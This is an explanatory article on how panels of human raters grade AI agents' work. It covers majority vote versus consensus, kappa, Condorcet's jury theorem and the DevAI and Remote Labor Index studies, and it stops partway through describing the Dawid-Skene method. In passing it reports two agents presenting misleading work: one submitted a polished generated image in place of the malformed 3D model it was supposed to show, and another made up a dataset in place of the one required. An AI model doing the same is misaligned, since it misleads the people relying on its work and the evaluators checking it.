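# Majority Vote, Consensus and Ground Truth in Human Evaluation of AI

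## How people grade the work of AI agents

In human evaluation of AI, people judge what an AI system produces. Developers and outside testers use the verdicts to compare systems and to train new ones. In the simplest case, one person marks one piece of work as acceptable or not. Most published evaluations use several people because even careful judges often disagree about the same work. The organisers then need a rule for deciding which verdict counts. They can count votes or have the judges talk until they agree. Some researchers prefer to keep the disagreement in the data, and others prefer a check that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, such as a program that inspects the result.

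An AI agent carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a browser. A person who judges an agent's output is a rater, and several raters judging the same items form a panel. Some evaluations break a task into requirements that a rater marks as met or not met. In the DevAI experiment, three experts graded coding agents this way. A majority verdict is the answer that more than half of the raters give when each judges alone. A consensus verdict is the answer they agree on after discussing their first judgements. Adjudication means settling disputed items after the first round, either through discussion or by bringing in a further expert.

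### Why the work needs human graders

Some agent tasks can be graded almost like a multiple-choice exam, against an answer key and without raters. *MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for agents that read images and operate simulated apps, in which a program checks whether the state of the apps changed during the run as the task required. But someone has to specify those changes in advance. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) points out that such checks take separate engineering for every task and are hard to extend to new apps. Test designers therefore tend to pick tasks that are easy to grade, which *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives as one reason why benchmark scores run ahead of AI's economic effects.

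Commissioned work rarely has an answer key. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark of the same name, built from real freelance projects. One project asks for a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company, set to a supplied voice-over, and many different videos would satisfy that client. The professionals who completed the projects took a median of 11.5 hours and a mean of 28.9, and they delivered 3D models, audio, floor plans and dozens of other kinds of file.

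An AI judge, a language model or agent that grades in place of a person, would be cheaper. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an attempt to build one for these projects. The judge opened the agent's work and the professional's in real applications and decided whether a client would accept the agent's version. Its builders set its passing threshold using four older models, whose work human raters had passed on 3.3% of projects overall. It then passed far too many projects by newer models, including 17.9% of GPT-5.5's, where human raters passed 6.25%, and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, where they passed 8.33%. It still ranked the models in roughly the right order, so it has some use for tracking relative progress. One of GPT-5.5's submissions shows why judging is difficult. Its attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom came from an image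 generator, while the 3D model it supposedly showed was untextured and malformed, which a judge would notice only by opening the 3D model and inspecting its geometry.

### Reference standard and ground truth

Researchers score other judgements, including those of AI judges, against a panel's verdicts, which then serve as a reference standard. The reference standard is meant to match the ground truth, which is the correct answer itself, but it may be wrong. Researchers often call both "ground truth". The Center for AI Safety uses the term for its column of human verdicts, and Wang and colleagues use it for labels that their raters settled by discussion.

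*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) is a benchmark about when an agent should check with its user before acting. Each of its 156 short scenarios gives an instruction, some context and one proposed action, and the agent can act, ask permission, ask for a missing fact, or refuse. For instance, if the user says to clean up generated files in a downloads folder, the proposed action might be to move a thumbnail to the trash, where it stays recoverable for 30 days, or to delete it permanently. Three computer-science students labelled every scenario independently, and Pochampally treats their majority labels as "an informed reference point, not as ground truth".

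A model's measured agreement changed by as much as 25.3 percentage points depending on which student was the reference, although the ranking of the ten models stayed fairly stable. Pochampally also wrote a crude keyword rule after seeing the scenarios. It matched the majority labels 69.1% of the time, more often than eight of the models did, but it did not respond to most of what the scenarios varied. When a pair of scenarios differed in a single important feature, such as whether the user could undo the action, the rule changed its answer in only 9 of 48 pairs.

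### From written criteria to one label

A panel evaluation usually begins with written criteria. Wang and colleagues asked only whether a phone agent had completed its task. *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) uses a more detailed rubric for agents in risky situations. It grades how far the agent's reasoning recognised the risk on four levels, sorts the agent's next step into one of six types, from carrying out the request to refusing it, and separately marks that step safe or unsafe. Finer criteria record more, but they also give raters more to disagree about. In DelegationBench, the students' agreement was measured with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. It was 0.543 on whether the agent should act at all and 0.437 on which of the four responses was right.

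The raters then judge alone so that a confident colleague can't sway their first impressions. Wang and colleagues recruited nine graduate students, who watched recordings of agents at work, reviewed the screenshots and actions, and marked each run a success or a failure. Two to four students judged each of the 931 runs. The organisers can use such independent judgements to calculate the agreement rate, which is the share of items on which two raters give the same answer. In this study, it averaged 88.4% across pairs of raters.

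Researchers settle disputed items in quite different ways. Wang and colleagues had the raters discuss each disputed run and finalise its label together. Ma and colleagues took the majority of three raters. Three is a popular number because three raters can't tie on a yes-or-no question, though that doesn't mean three are enough. With more than two possible answers, three raters can fail to produce a majority. The DelegationBench students gave three different answers on 7 of the 156 scenarios, and Pochampally compared the models with the panel on the other 149.

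Shang and colleagues had a reviewer make the final decision on human labels. They used these labels to validate a panel of AI judges. When the judges disagreed, the researchers took the majority vote, and they excluded items with no majority from the main results.

When raters use a numerical scale, the best way to resolve a disagreement can depend on its size. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) had a language model rate how heavily test questions draw on various abilities and kinds of knowledge, on levels from 0 to 5 or above, and checked it against human ratings. The team settled small gaps between the human raters by vote and large ones in a Delphi meeting, a structured procedure in which experts state their judgements, learn what the others thought and why, and then judge again. This makes sense because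 two people who answer 3 and 4 probably read the question the same way, while answers of 0 and 4 suggest that one of them misunderstood the question or the scale.

Organisers usually publish one label per item, and the label alone does not show how the panel voted. Of the 149 majority labels in DelegationBench, 79 were unanimous and 70 were two-to-one, so nearly half could have flipped if one rater had voted differently. One way to test such labels is to compare them with the judgments of a held-out rater, who took no part in producing them. When Pochampally held out each student in turn, that student agreed with the other two on 73.8% to 79.8% of scenarios. The best model matched the full panel's majority 73.4% of the time, which is far from perfect but only slightly below the students' range.

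### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on 240 large projects, most of them bought from freelancers on the platform Upwork. Each project comes with the client's brief, the input files and the finished work of a paid professional. The agent receives the brief and the files. A rater then compares its work with the professional's, chooses one of three grades and justifies the choice in writing. A 1 means that a reasonable client would not accept the agent's work. A 2 means that the client would accept it and that it satisfies the brief as well as the professional's work does. A 3 means that it is also better overall.

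Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists for each project. They found that an agent could satisfy the listed points and still fall short of professional standards, particularly in design, so they switched to a single overall judgement. They told raters to judge as a reasonable client would and to set aside personal taste. Raters could spend up to 20 minutes on a comparison and took 11.4 minutes on average.

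Three raters judge each piece of work independently, and the majority decides. The main score, the automation rate, is the share of projects that earn a 2 or a 3. In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, scored 2.5%, or six of 240 projects. One mistaken acceptance raises the score by 0.4 percentage points. For a related measure of cost savings, the team rechecked all the agent work that the raters had passed.

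Because nearly every agent failed nearly every project, the team also had raters compare two agents' work, using the professional's work as a guide. Raters could prefer either one or call them equal, and if the three raters gave three different answers, the team recorded a tie. Two raters gave the same answer 56.9% of the time and picked opposite winners only 5.9% of the time.

Scores have since climbed quickly. In July 2026, the leaderboard in Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* had Claude Fable 5 at 15.8%, Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.33% and GPT-5.5 at 6.25%. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The research organisation Epoch AI instead grades agents on tasks that its own staff do, against the standard it expects of an employee. Hong (2026), in *How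 good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met that standard. Human grading on this scale is slow and expensive, which Scale Labs lists as a limitation because it makes frequent testing of new agents difficult.

### Agreement rate and kappa

Mazeika and colleagues report an agreement rate of 94.4% for the automation rate, but this may not be strong evidence that the raters judged the work well. The more lopsided the answers are, the more often raters will agree by chance. Two people who passed every item without looking would agree 100% of the time.

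Kappa corrects for this. It is the agreement that raters achieved beyond chance, divided by the most that they could have achieved beyond chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The chance agreement for two raters is a sum over the possible answers. Each answer adds the share of items to which one rater gave it multiplied by the share to which the other did. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would give.

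In one part of DelegationBench, agents carried out tasks with simulated tools, and a program checked whether their tool calls matched the intended action exactly. Pochampally suspected that the program was too strict, so two reviewers judged 200 of the calls without knowing which model had made each call, how the program had scored it or what the other reviewer thought. They agreed on 191 of the calls (95.5%), but kappa was only 0.173.

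Both reviewers had marked almost everything as correct. Putting 0.955 and 0.173 into the formula and solving for chance agreement gives 0.9456. Two people who assigned labels at random, but at the same rates as the reviewers, would therefore be expected to agree on about 189 of the 200 calls. The reviewers agreed on 191, which is about 1.9 more than chance. Perfect agreement would have been about 10.9 more than chance, and 1.9 divided by 10.9 is about 0.17.

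A table of counts shows how this happens. The individual counts are invented, but their total and the number of agreements are correct.

| | Reviewer B: correct | Reviewer B: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A: correct | 190 | 9 | 199 |
| Reviewer A: wrong | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 190 | 10 | 200 |

Reviewer A marks 99.5% of the calls correct and reviewer B marks 95% correct, so their chance agreement is 0.995 × 0.95 + 0.005 × 0.05 = 0.9455. Their observed agreement is 0.955, which gives a kappa of (0.955 − 0.9455) / (1 − 0.9455), or 0.174. The published kappa is 0.173. No two-label table with 191 agreements gives exactly that value, and none comes closer than this one, so the real audit probably allowed a third answer.

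The low figure does not mean that the reviewers were careless. In the invented table, both reviewers accepted 190 calls, but both rejected only one of the ten calls that either rejected. A sample with so few bad calls offers little evidence on whether two people would recognise a bad call. If the same 191 agreements had come from a sample split evenly between correct and wrong calls, kappa would have been about 0.91.

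Raters in the phone-agent study agreed less often, on 88.4% of runs, but the final labels were split almost evenly between successes (52.8%) and failures (47.2%). If the individual raters used the two labels in about those proportions, chance agreement was close to 50% and kappa was about 0.77, far higher than for the panel that agreed more often.

The 94.4% agreement rate for the Remote Labor Index was measured when no agent passed more than 2.5% of projects. An exact kappa would require each rater's own pass rate, but two raters who each passed a random 3% of projects would already agree 94.2% of the time. The early figure is therefore weak evidence that raters could recognize the rare acceptable project. With an agent that passes 41% of projects, chance agreement drops to about 52%, and a 94.4% agreement rate would correspond to a kappa of about 0.88. It is uncertain whether raters can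 keep agreement that high. Mazeika and colleagues expected it to fall as agents' work became more complex, and suggested using more experienced raters and giving them more time per project.

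## Three experts who graded coding agents twice

The Remote Labor Index decides each verdict by vote, while Wang and colleagues had their raters discuss disputed phone-agent runs. In *Agent-as-a-Judge*, Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues (2024) had three experts grade the same work alone and then together, so the panel's majority verdict can be compared with its consensus verdict.

The experts graded agents on DevAI, a benchmark of 55 tasks that each ask an agent to build a small AI application. Each task has a request in plain language and a list of requirements, with 365 requirements across the benchmark. One task asks for a program that recognises emotion in recorded speech. Its seven requirements include loading a named dataset in a particular file, removing noise from the recordings and saving the program's accuracy to a results folder. An agent can't measure accuracy properly before it has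 built the model, so DevAI lists each requirement's prerequisites and can withhold credit if they aren't met.

MetaGPT, GPT-Pilot and OpenHands each attempted every task using GPT-4o, a model from May 2024, with a limit of 30 minutes per task. These systems have long been superseded. *ProjDevBench* (2026) tests newer agents such as Claude Code and Codex CLI on whole software projects, using models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since overtaken. DevAI's scores are now only of historical interest, but the grading still matters because three people judged the same 1,095 results twice.

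### First alone, then together

The three experts were among the paper's authors, and each had more than five years of experience in AI research and development, according to the conference version, *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2025). They discussed basic standards and then worked alone with little more than a scorecard. Zhuge and colleagues kept the instructions minimal to see the biases that an ordinary evaluation would have. The experts spent 16.5, 19.5 and 22 hours on this round, a total of 58 hours. That is about seven minutes for each attempt at a task, and roughly one minute per requirement.

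Afterwards, the experts wrote down how they had handled unclear cases. Expert 38bb accepted code if it ran and met the requirement, and chose a starting point for the program if the agent hadn't provided one. Expert 231a saw no need to run the code, but wanted each function to be in the file that the user had named. Expert cn9o took the requirements literally but was lenient about vague wording, and judged the code by eye without running it. Two experts could therefore follow their own rules correctly and still give different verdicts on the same faulty program.

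In the second round, the three experts explained their reasons for the verdicts on which they differed and debated until they agreed on every requirement. This took 9.5 hours, or 28.5 hours of expert time in total. The study used their consensus as its final verdict on the agents. GPT-Pilot met 44.8% of the requirements, OpenHands 42.9% and MetaGPT 22.1%. When a requirement counted only if its prerequisites were also met, the figures fell to 29.0%, 28.7% and 6.6%. GPT-Pilot and OpenHands each completed one whole task, and MetaGPT completed none.

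### How often the discussion overturned the vote

DevAI's designers tried to make every requirement an explicit yes-or-no question that was easy to check. Even so, any two experts disagreed on roughly 10% to 30% of requirements in the first round. The table shows how often their first verdicts matched the later consensus.

| Match with the consensus | MetaGPT | GPT-Pilot | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
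| Expert 38bb | 92.6% | 91.0% | 89.9% |
| Expert 231a | 92.1% | 87.4% | 89.1% |
| Expert cn9o | 83.3% | 76.2% | 78.2% |
| Majority of the three | 95.1% | 94.0% | 94.3% |

Zhuge and colleagues give two explanations for the disagreements. Building an AI application takes many steps, and a rater can easily miss a brief error message that reveals a serious fault. The experts also resolved ambiguities differently, and the team accepts that the resulting disagreements were not necessarily mistakes. Both explanations are plausible, since an expert who spends a minute on each requirement will miss things, and three experts who each followed private rules would have disagreed even if nobody had missed anything.

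The match rates can also be used to estimate how often the panel split. This requires assuming that the discussion left unanimous verdicts alone, which is likely because the team treated those verdicts as trustworthy. Every split was then two against one. If the majority won the discussion, one expert's first verdict ended up differing from the consensus. If the lone dissenter won, two experts' first verdicts did. Adding up the three experts' mismatch rates therefore counts every split once and every win for a dissenter a second time. Those wins are exactly the cases in which the majority verdict differs from the consensus, so:

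share of requirements with a split = sum of the experts' mismatch rates − the majority's mismatch rate

For GPT-Pilot, this gives 9.02 + 12.57 + 23.77 − 6.02, or about 39%. The share is about 27% for MetaGPT and 37% for OpenHands. In total, the experts split on about 380 of the 1,095 verdicts, and the lone dissenter persuaded the other two in about 61 of these, or one in six. The experts had about a minute and a half of meeting time for each disputed verdict, although they may have settled many similar disputes at once.

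Zhuge and colleagues use the match rates to support the consensus. They reason that a vote cancels out some individual errors, so if the consensus is close to the truth, the majority should match it better than any single expert does. It did, but this would happen whenever each expert lost most of the disputes in which they were outnumbered. A panel whose members gave way to the larger side would produce the same pattern, whether or not that side was right.

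### Testing the advice to add a debate

Zhuge and colleagues recommend two ways to reduce human error. One is to add a round of debate in which raters present evidence and can change their minds. The other is to take the majority vote of a larger panel, preferably more than five people. They favour debate because experts are expensive and a small panel's majority vote was still wrong about 5% of the time.

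That 5% is the weak point in the argument. With no independent answer key, it measures how often the majority disagreed with the same three people's later consensus. The study would count a changed verdict as a majority error whether a lone dissenter had pointed out an error message that the others had overlooked or had persuaded them to abandon a correct verdict. The consensus has an error rate of zero by definition, although the team acknowledges that it probably contains some mistakes.

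For the conference version, the team recruited ten master's or doctoral students in AI-related fields who had no direct connection to the work. Each spent a little over an hour judging seven of OpenHands' attempts, covering 42 requirements. Zhuge and colleagues report that the students' majority matched the consensus on 40 requirements (95.23%), compared with 39 for the original three-expert majority. The team takes this to suggest that a larger panel gets closer to the consensus. The team also re-examined the remaining disagreements and concluded that the consensus was right.

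The same figures can be read less favourably. The students' majority matched the experts' original majority on 97.67% of the requirements, or all but one. The experts' discussion had overturned their own vote on three of the 42, so the students must have sided with the original vote on two of those three and with the consensus on one. Three cases are far too few to show that the discussion did harm, but they don't support the claim that it helped. The team that ruled in favour of the consensus was also judging its own work. The result is more reassuring about the other 39 requirements, where the vote, the discussion and the students' majority all gave the same answer.

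### What the discussion cost

An expert's first round took about 19 hours on average, so the 28.5 hours of discussion took as much time as adding one and a half raters. The whole evaluation took 86.5 hours. Five experts voting without discussion would have needed about 97 hours, about 10 more than the team spent, and six would have needed 116. The objection that a larger panel takes too much time is therefore weak for a panel of five, but reasonable for more than five.

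The discussion took about 28 minutes of expert time for each verdict it changed. Whether that time would have been better spent on two more votes depends on how many of the changes were corrections, and there is no way to tell from the study. The two methods also deal with different problems. More raters would help with overlooked error messages, because different people are likely to overlook different ones. They would help less with unclear rules, because the majority verdict would reflect whichever reading of the rules was most common. Experts can settle on one reading through discussion, but written instructions can also specify one. For example, if the team had decided at the start whether raters had to run the code, the experts might have had far fewer disputes.

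### The consensus as a standard for AI judges

Zhuge and colleagues also evaluated two kinds of AI judge against the consensus. The simpler kind was a language model that read the material it was given and returned a verdict. The other, which they call Agent-as-a-Judge, was an agent that mapped the project's files, found and read the ones relevant to a requirement, and could extract information from the log of the coding agent's steps. A language model then used this evidence to decide whether the coding agent had met the requirement.

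*Automatically Benchmarking LLM Code Agents through Agent-Driven Annotation and Evaluation* (2025) describes DevAI as the first use of this approach to evaluate coding agents, but criticises it for mainly checking whether programs run and produce correctly formatted output.

The team tested each judge with and without the logs. The table's last row excludes cn9o, whose first verdicts were furthest from the consensus.

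| Match with the consensus | MetaGPT | GPT-Pilot | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, without logs | 84.2% | 65.3% | 60.4% |
| Language model, with logs | 68.9% | 71.9% | 70.8% |
| Judging agent, without logs | 88.5% | 83.9% | 90.4% |
| Judging agent, with logs | 92.1% | 86.6% | 90.2% |
| Average of the three experts | 89.3% | 84.9% | 85.7% |
| Average without cn9o | 92.4% | 89.2% | 89.5% |

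The judging agent was clearly better than the plain language model. When judging OpenHands' work without logs, the language model accepted only 11.5% of requirements, while the experts accepted 42.9% by consensus. The language model's chance-corrected agreement with that consensus (kappa) was about 0.11, compared with 0.80 for the judging agent.

Zhuge and colleagues also suggest that the judging agent could be more useful than an average human rater working alone, and in a lay summary for the conference they call its reliability "human-level". With the logs, the judging agent matched the consensus more often than the average expert did for all three coding agents. Without them, it did so only for OpenHands. The comparison also depends heavily on one expert, cn9o. Against the average of the other two experts, the judging agent matched the consensus more often only on OpenHands' work, and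 by less than one percentage point. It never matched the consensus as often as the majority verdict did.

The experts had an unfair advantage in this comparison because they had written the standard themselves, and each could argue for their first verdict during the discussion. An AI judge had no such influence, which makes its results more impressive.

But the judging agent had an advantage too, because Zhuge and colleagues tested it on work they had used to design it. They built eight components and chose among them by checking which ones improved the agent's match with the consensus on OpenHands' work. With only the component that asks a language model for a verdict, the agent matched the consensus 65.0% of the time. Adding the file map, the file reader and the file finder raised this to 90.4%. The team rejected a search component, which reduced the match to 86.1%, and left out planning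 and memory. They also compared several ways of shortening GPT-Pilot's logs, which gave results from 82.5% to 86.6%, and the main result for GPT-Pilot equals the best of these. The experts, however, had no chance to adjust their rules to the consensus before they graded. A fair test of the judging agent would need new tasks whose consensus verdicts were not used to design it.

Two cases from the conference version show how hard a mismatch is to interpret. One requirement was that the agent should have "tuned" settings such as the learning rate in a certain file. The AI judge accepted the work because the settings were there, while the experts rejected it because they thought the settings should adjust during training. They disagreed partly about what "tuned" means. In the other case, OpenHands made up a dataset and used it in place of a well-known collection of news articles. Zhuge and colleagues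 write that the experts noticed the substitution and the AI judge did not, but their table of verdicts shows the AI judge rejecting the work and the experts accepting it. Either the table or the explanation must be wrong, and if the table is right, the AI judge was marked wrong for catching the fake data.

A match rate also doesn't show whether a judge's mistakes favour one agent over another. Without the logs, the judging agent matched the consensus on 83.9% of GPT-Pilot's requirements. But with prerequisites counted, it gave GPT-Pilot 39.9% and OpenHands 26.5%, while the experts scored them almost equally, at 29.0% and 28.7%. The judge had performed about as well as an average expert, but its scores would have misled someone choosing between the two agents.

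The savings are more convincing than the claim about accuracy. The judging agent cost $30.58 and took about two hours. Zhuge and colleagues put the human evaluation at $1,297.50, assuming a wage of $15 an hour, and calculate a saving of nearly 98%. That compares one AI judge with three experts and their discussion. A single expert would cost about $290, which reduces the saving to about 89%. But experts with five years of experience usually earn far more than $15 an hour, so the real saving would probably be larger.

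Better models also seem to make better judges. When the team replaced GPT-4o with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the judging agent's match with the experts' consensus rose from 90.2% to 93.0%. Today's models are far more capable and may well predict such a consensus more accurately. But these predictions are only as valuable as the consensus itself, and if it contains errors, scores measured against it can mislead in ways that only an outside check can detect.

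### Comparing an AI judge with a held-out rater

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) holds out each human rater in turn, as Pochampally did, so that raters get no credit for agreeing with a verdict they helped to produce. It compares how well the held-out rater and the AI judge match the remaining raters, with an allowance for the AI's lower cost. The AI passes if it does better than the held-out rater in at least half of these comparisons. In DevAI, the test would compare how well the AI judge and cn9o each matched the first verdicts of 38bb and 231a, then do the same with each of the other two experts held out.

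*AltRA-Test* (2026) repeatedly draws three human verdicts per item, replaces one with the AI's verdict, and checks whether agreement within the panel falls by more than a small margin. Both tests remove the advantage that the experts had in DevAI, but neither can establish that the human raters were right.

The choice of comparison can change the conclusion. In *Neurodata Without Boredom* (2026), two people and several AI agents used the same rubric to grade code that converts neuroscience data from one format to another. Each person agreed most closely with the other person, and the AI judge that had a reference solution agreed most closely with another AI judge. The AI judges appeared to apply a standard of their own. They caught most of the faults the first person had flagged, but also flagged many things that person had accepted. The researchers found the judge with a reference solution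 useful for scoring, but warned against relying on unsupervised AI judges alone to certify that code is correct.

In *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, You, Cai and colleagues (2026) compare five AI judges of this kind on three benchmarks. The benefits of letting a judge gather its own evidence were uneven. The researchers point out that these benchmarks mostly test whether a judge's choices match people's preferences, and they call for new ones that test how reliably a judge finds the evidence it needs.

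## The case for counting independent votes

The DevAI experts replaced some of their majority verdicts with a consensus whose accuracy nobody could check. They could have stopped after the first round and counted the votes. The best-known argument for doing so is a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. It shows that a majority of fairly good judges can be much more accurate than any one of them if they make their mistakes independently.

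### Condorcet's jury theorem

Grofman, Owen and Feld (1983), in *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth*, set out the theorem and its assumptions. A question has two possible answers, one of which is correct, and neither is more likely than the other beforehand. Every member of the group answers correctly with the same probability, p. The members' answers are independent, so learning that one member is right doesn't change the chance that another is. In a group with an odd number of members, N, a majority takes m = (N + 1)/2 votes, and the probability that the majority is right is:

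P(N) = Σ C(N, h) × p^h × (1 − p)^(N − h), summed over h = m, m + 1, ..., N

Here h is the number of members who are right, and C(N, h) is the number of ways to pick h people out of N. As the group grows, the majority's accuracy rises towards 100% if p is above one half and falls towards zero if p is below one half.

If three independent raters are each right 80% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384, so the majority is right 89.6% of the time. That rises to 94.2% with five raters, 96.7% with seven, and over 99% with thirteen. But if each rater is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 35.2% of the time with three raters and 31.7% with five, so adding raters makes the verdict worse.

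Adding two raters to the panel of three raises its accuracy from 89.6% to 94.2% if each rater is independently right 80% of the time. The new raters can change the verdict only if the first three split two to one and both new raters side with the minority. The first three are wrong by a single vote 9.6% of the time, and both new raters are right 64% of the time, so they correct 6.1% of all verdicts. The first three are right by a single vote 38.4% of the time, and both new raters are wrong 4% of the time, so they change 1.5% of all verdicts from right to wrong. The net gain is 4.6 percentage points.

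A larger majority is also more likely to be right. With the same three raters, a unanimous verdict is right 98.5% of the time and a two-to-one verdict 80%, the same as a single rater, because two opposing votes cancel out. The DevAI experts split on roughly a third of their verdicts, and for those the vote gave little more assurance than a single expert would have.

### Cheap votes without pressure from colleagues

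Voting is also convenient. Raters can work at different times and places. The organiser can add a rater months later, leave one out, or recount the votes under another rule, and anyone with the individual votes can reproduce the result. A discussion leaves no record unless someone writes one, and nobody can rerun it with one participant missing.

Separate voting also protects the panel from a dominant colleague. Grofman and colleagues describe a large group whose members are each right 60% of the time but copy an opinion leader on one question in five. When the leader is wrong, only 80% of the others vote independently and 60% of those are right, so just 48% of the group has the correct answer, short of a majority. The group is therefore right only when its leader is, 60% of the time, whereas without the copying it would almost always be right. The damage is smaller in a small panel but still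 considerable. If two of three raters with 80% accuracy copied the third half of the time, their majority would be right 82.4% of the time instead of 89.6%.

Rules more elaborate than a majority vote may not be worth the extra effort. Hastie and Kameda (2005), in *The Robust Beauty of Majority Rules in Group Decisions*, simulated nine ways of reaching a group decision. Majority and plurality voting performed about as well as rules that take the group much more work, such as averaging every member's numerical estimates. In an experiment in *Group Performance Depends on the Majority Rule*, people in groups of five or seven each looked at a noisy display and voted on whether it contained a signal. The groups did best under a simple majority and got worse as the required majority grew. This is evidence against requiring unanimous votes, though reaching unanimity through discussion is a different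 process.

Voting also tolerates some laziness. A rater who knows that two colleagues will judge the same item may be tempted to skim it. *Democracy Under Uncertainty* (Kameda, Tsukasaki and colleagues, 2010) modelled groups whose members could put in effort or rely on the efforts of others. Because each extra contributor adds less than the one before, the model predicts that some members will work while others rely on them, and an experiment found the same mixture. Majority and plurality voting still left members better off, net of their effort, than following the group's best member. The Condorcet figures show the same diminishing returns. Going from one rater to three adds 9.6 points of accuracy, from three to five adds 4.6, and from five to seven adds 2.5.

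### Testing the theorem on the DevAI experts

The DevAI experts were not equally close to their later consensus, but the formula needs only a small change. If three independent raters are right with probabilities a, b and c, their majority is right with probability:

ab + ac + bc − 2abc

Each of the first three terms covers the cases where a particular pair is right. All three include the case where everyone is right, so the last term removes two of the three copies. With each expert's match rate for GPT-Pilot (91.0%, 87.4% and 76.2%), the formula gives 94.3%.

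| Majority's match with the consensus | MetaGPT | GPT-Pilot | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected if errors were independent | 97.1% | 94.3% | 94.8% |
| Observed by Zhuge and colleagues | 95.1% | 94.0% | 94.3% |

For GPT-Pilot and OpenHands, the majority departed from the consensus about as often as expected if the experts' errors were independent. For MetaGPT, it departed on 18 requirements, compared with an expected 11. In total there were about 61 departures, compared with an expected 51. This suggests that the experts rarely made the same mistakes, which seems to support voting.

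However, the calculation can't prove that the experts' errors were independent, because it uses agreement with the consensus in place of accuracy. Suppose all three experts wrongly accepted the same 36 of GPT-Pilot's 365 requirements. If the discussion left unanimous verdicts alone, as seems likely, the consensus would contain the same 36 mistakes, and each expert would be counted as correct on them. Every number in the table would stay the same even though about a tenth of the reference standard was wrong. Shared mistakes like these threaten a majority vote the most, and they can be detected only by comparing the verdicts with correct answers from another source.

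### Correlated errors

Raters who work separately can still make correlated errors, meaning they tend to make mistakes on the same items. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that this can happen even when people never influence one another, because they share evidence, concepts, methods or working conditions. For example, three raters who look at the same attractive picture of a bathroom and don't open the 3D model will probably all pass it.

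In an invented example, the evidence is clear on 80% of requirements, and each rater is right on those 95% of the time. On the other 20%, the evidence is misleading, and each rater is right only 20% of the time. Each rater's overall accuracy is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 80%, the same as before. But if one rater gets a requirement wrong, a second rater also gets it wrong 65% of the time, compared with 20% if their errors were independent.

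| Majority's accuracy | One rater | Three | Five | Very many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 80% | 89.6% | 94.2% | nearly 100% |
| Correlated errors | 80% | 81.5% | 81.1% | 80% |

Going from one rater to three now adds only 1.5 points, and going from three to five slightly lowers accuracy. A larger panel corrects the few mistakes raters make on clear requirements, but it is wrong more often on misleading ones. Each rater is more likely to be wrong than right on those, and by Condorcet's theorem, adding such raters makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

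The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a tension between two of the theorem's assumptions, that raters' errors are independent and that raters are competent. Errors may look independent once we hold fixed everything that affects all the raters, such as the quality of the evidence. But some of those fixed conditions will be misleading, and under them the raters are usually wrong. Real decisions therefore seldom meet both assumptions. A huge panel does about as well as its evidence allows, so an organiser with misleading evidence should improve it, for example by having raters run the program, before paying for more votes. Raters with different backgrounds and methods would also help, since they are less likely to be misled by the same thing.

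### Giving better raters more weight

A simple majority treats every rater alike, which wastes information if some are much better than others. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, show how to weight the votes of independent raters when the two answers are equally likely beforehand. The best weight for a rater who is right with probability p is proportional to the logarithm of that rater's odds of being right:

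weight = log(p / (1 − p))

A rater who guesses at random gets a weight of zero. A rater who is usually wrong gets a negative weight, so their "yes" counts as evidence for "no".

In one of their examples, three raters are right 55%, 60% and 70% of the time. With natural logarithms, the raters' weights are 0.20, 0.41 and 0.85. The strongest rater outweighs the other two combined, so the panel should follow that person and be right 70% of the time, compared with 67.3% for a simple majority.

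Multiplying the probabilities shows why this works. Suppose the most accurate rater marks a requirement as met and the other two mark it as not met. If it really is met, the chance of these votes is 0.70 × 0.45 × 0.40 = 0.126. If it isn't, the chance is 0.30 × 0.55 × 0.60 = 0.099. The requirement is therefore more likely met than not, by 56% to 44%. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the rule can be written as a weighted vote.

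If the weakest rater improves from 55% to 65%, the two weaker votes together outweigh the strongest, and a simple majority becomes the best rule and is right 71.9% of the time. Weighting can also help when no single rater decides the result. In a panel with two raters at 90% and three at 60%, a simple majority is right 87.7% of the time, which is worse than either strong rater alone. The best weighted vote follows the two strong raters when they agree and the majority of the other three when they disagree, and it is right 92.7% of the time.

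For a panel of three, though, weighting changes a verdict only if one rater is much more accurate than the other two. To outvote two raters who are each right 80% of the time, the third must be right more than 94.1% of the time. In DevAI, expert 38bb was closest to the consensus on all three agents. But even if each expert's rate of agreement with the consensus were their true accuracy, 38bb's weight would never exceed the other two experts' combined weight, so a weighted vote would have given the same verdicts as a simple one.

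### The Dawid-Skene method

To use these weights, an organiser must know how accurate each rater is. Grofman and colleagues suggest that without an answer key, agreement with the majority can stand in for accuracy. This overstates the accuracy of raters on a small panel, because each person's own vote helps to form the majority. Three people who guess at random will each agree with their majority 75% of the time.

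The statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a more careful method in 1979. It estimates the correct answers and the raters' error rates together, and it allows for raters who are strict or lenient. For requirements that are either met or not met, it works as follows:

1. Give each requirement a provisional probability of being met, such as the share of raters who marked it as met.
2. Use these probabilities to estimate how common met requirements are. For each rater, estimate how often they accept requirements that are met and how often they accept requirements that aren't.
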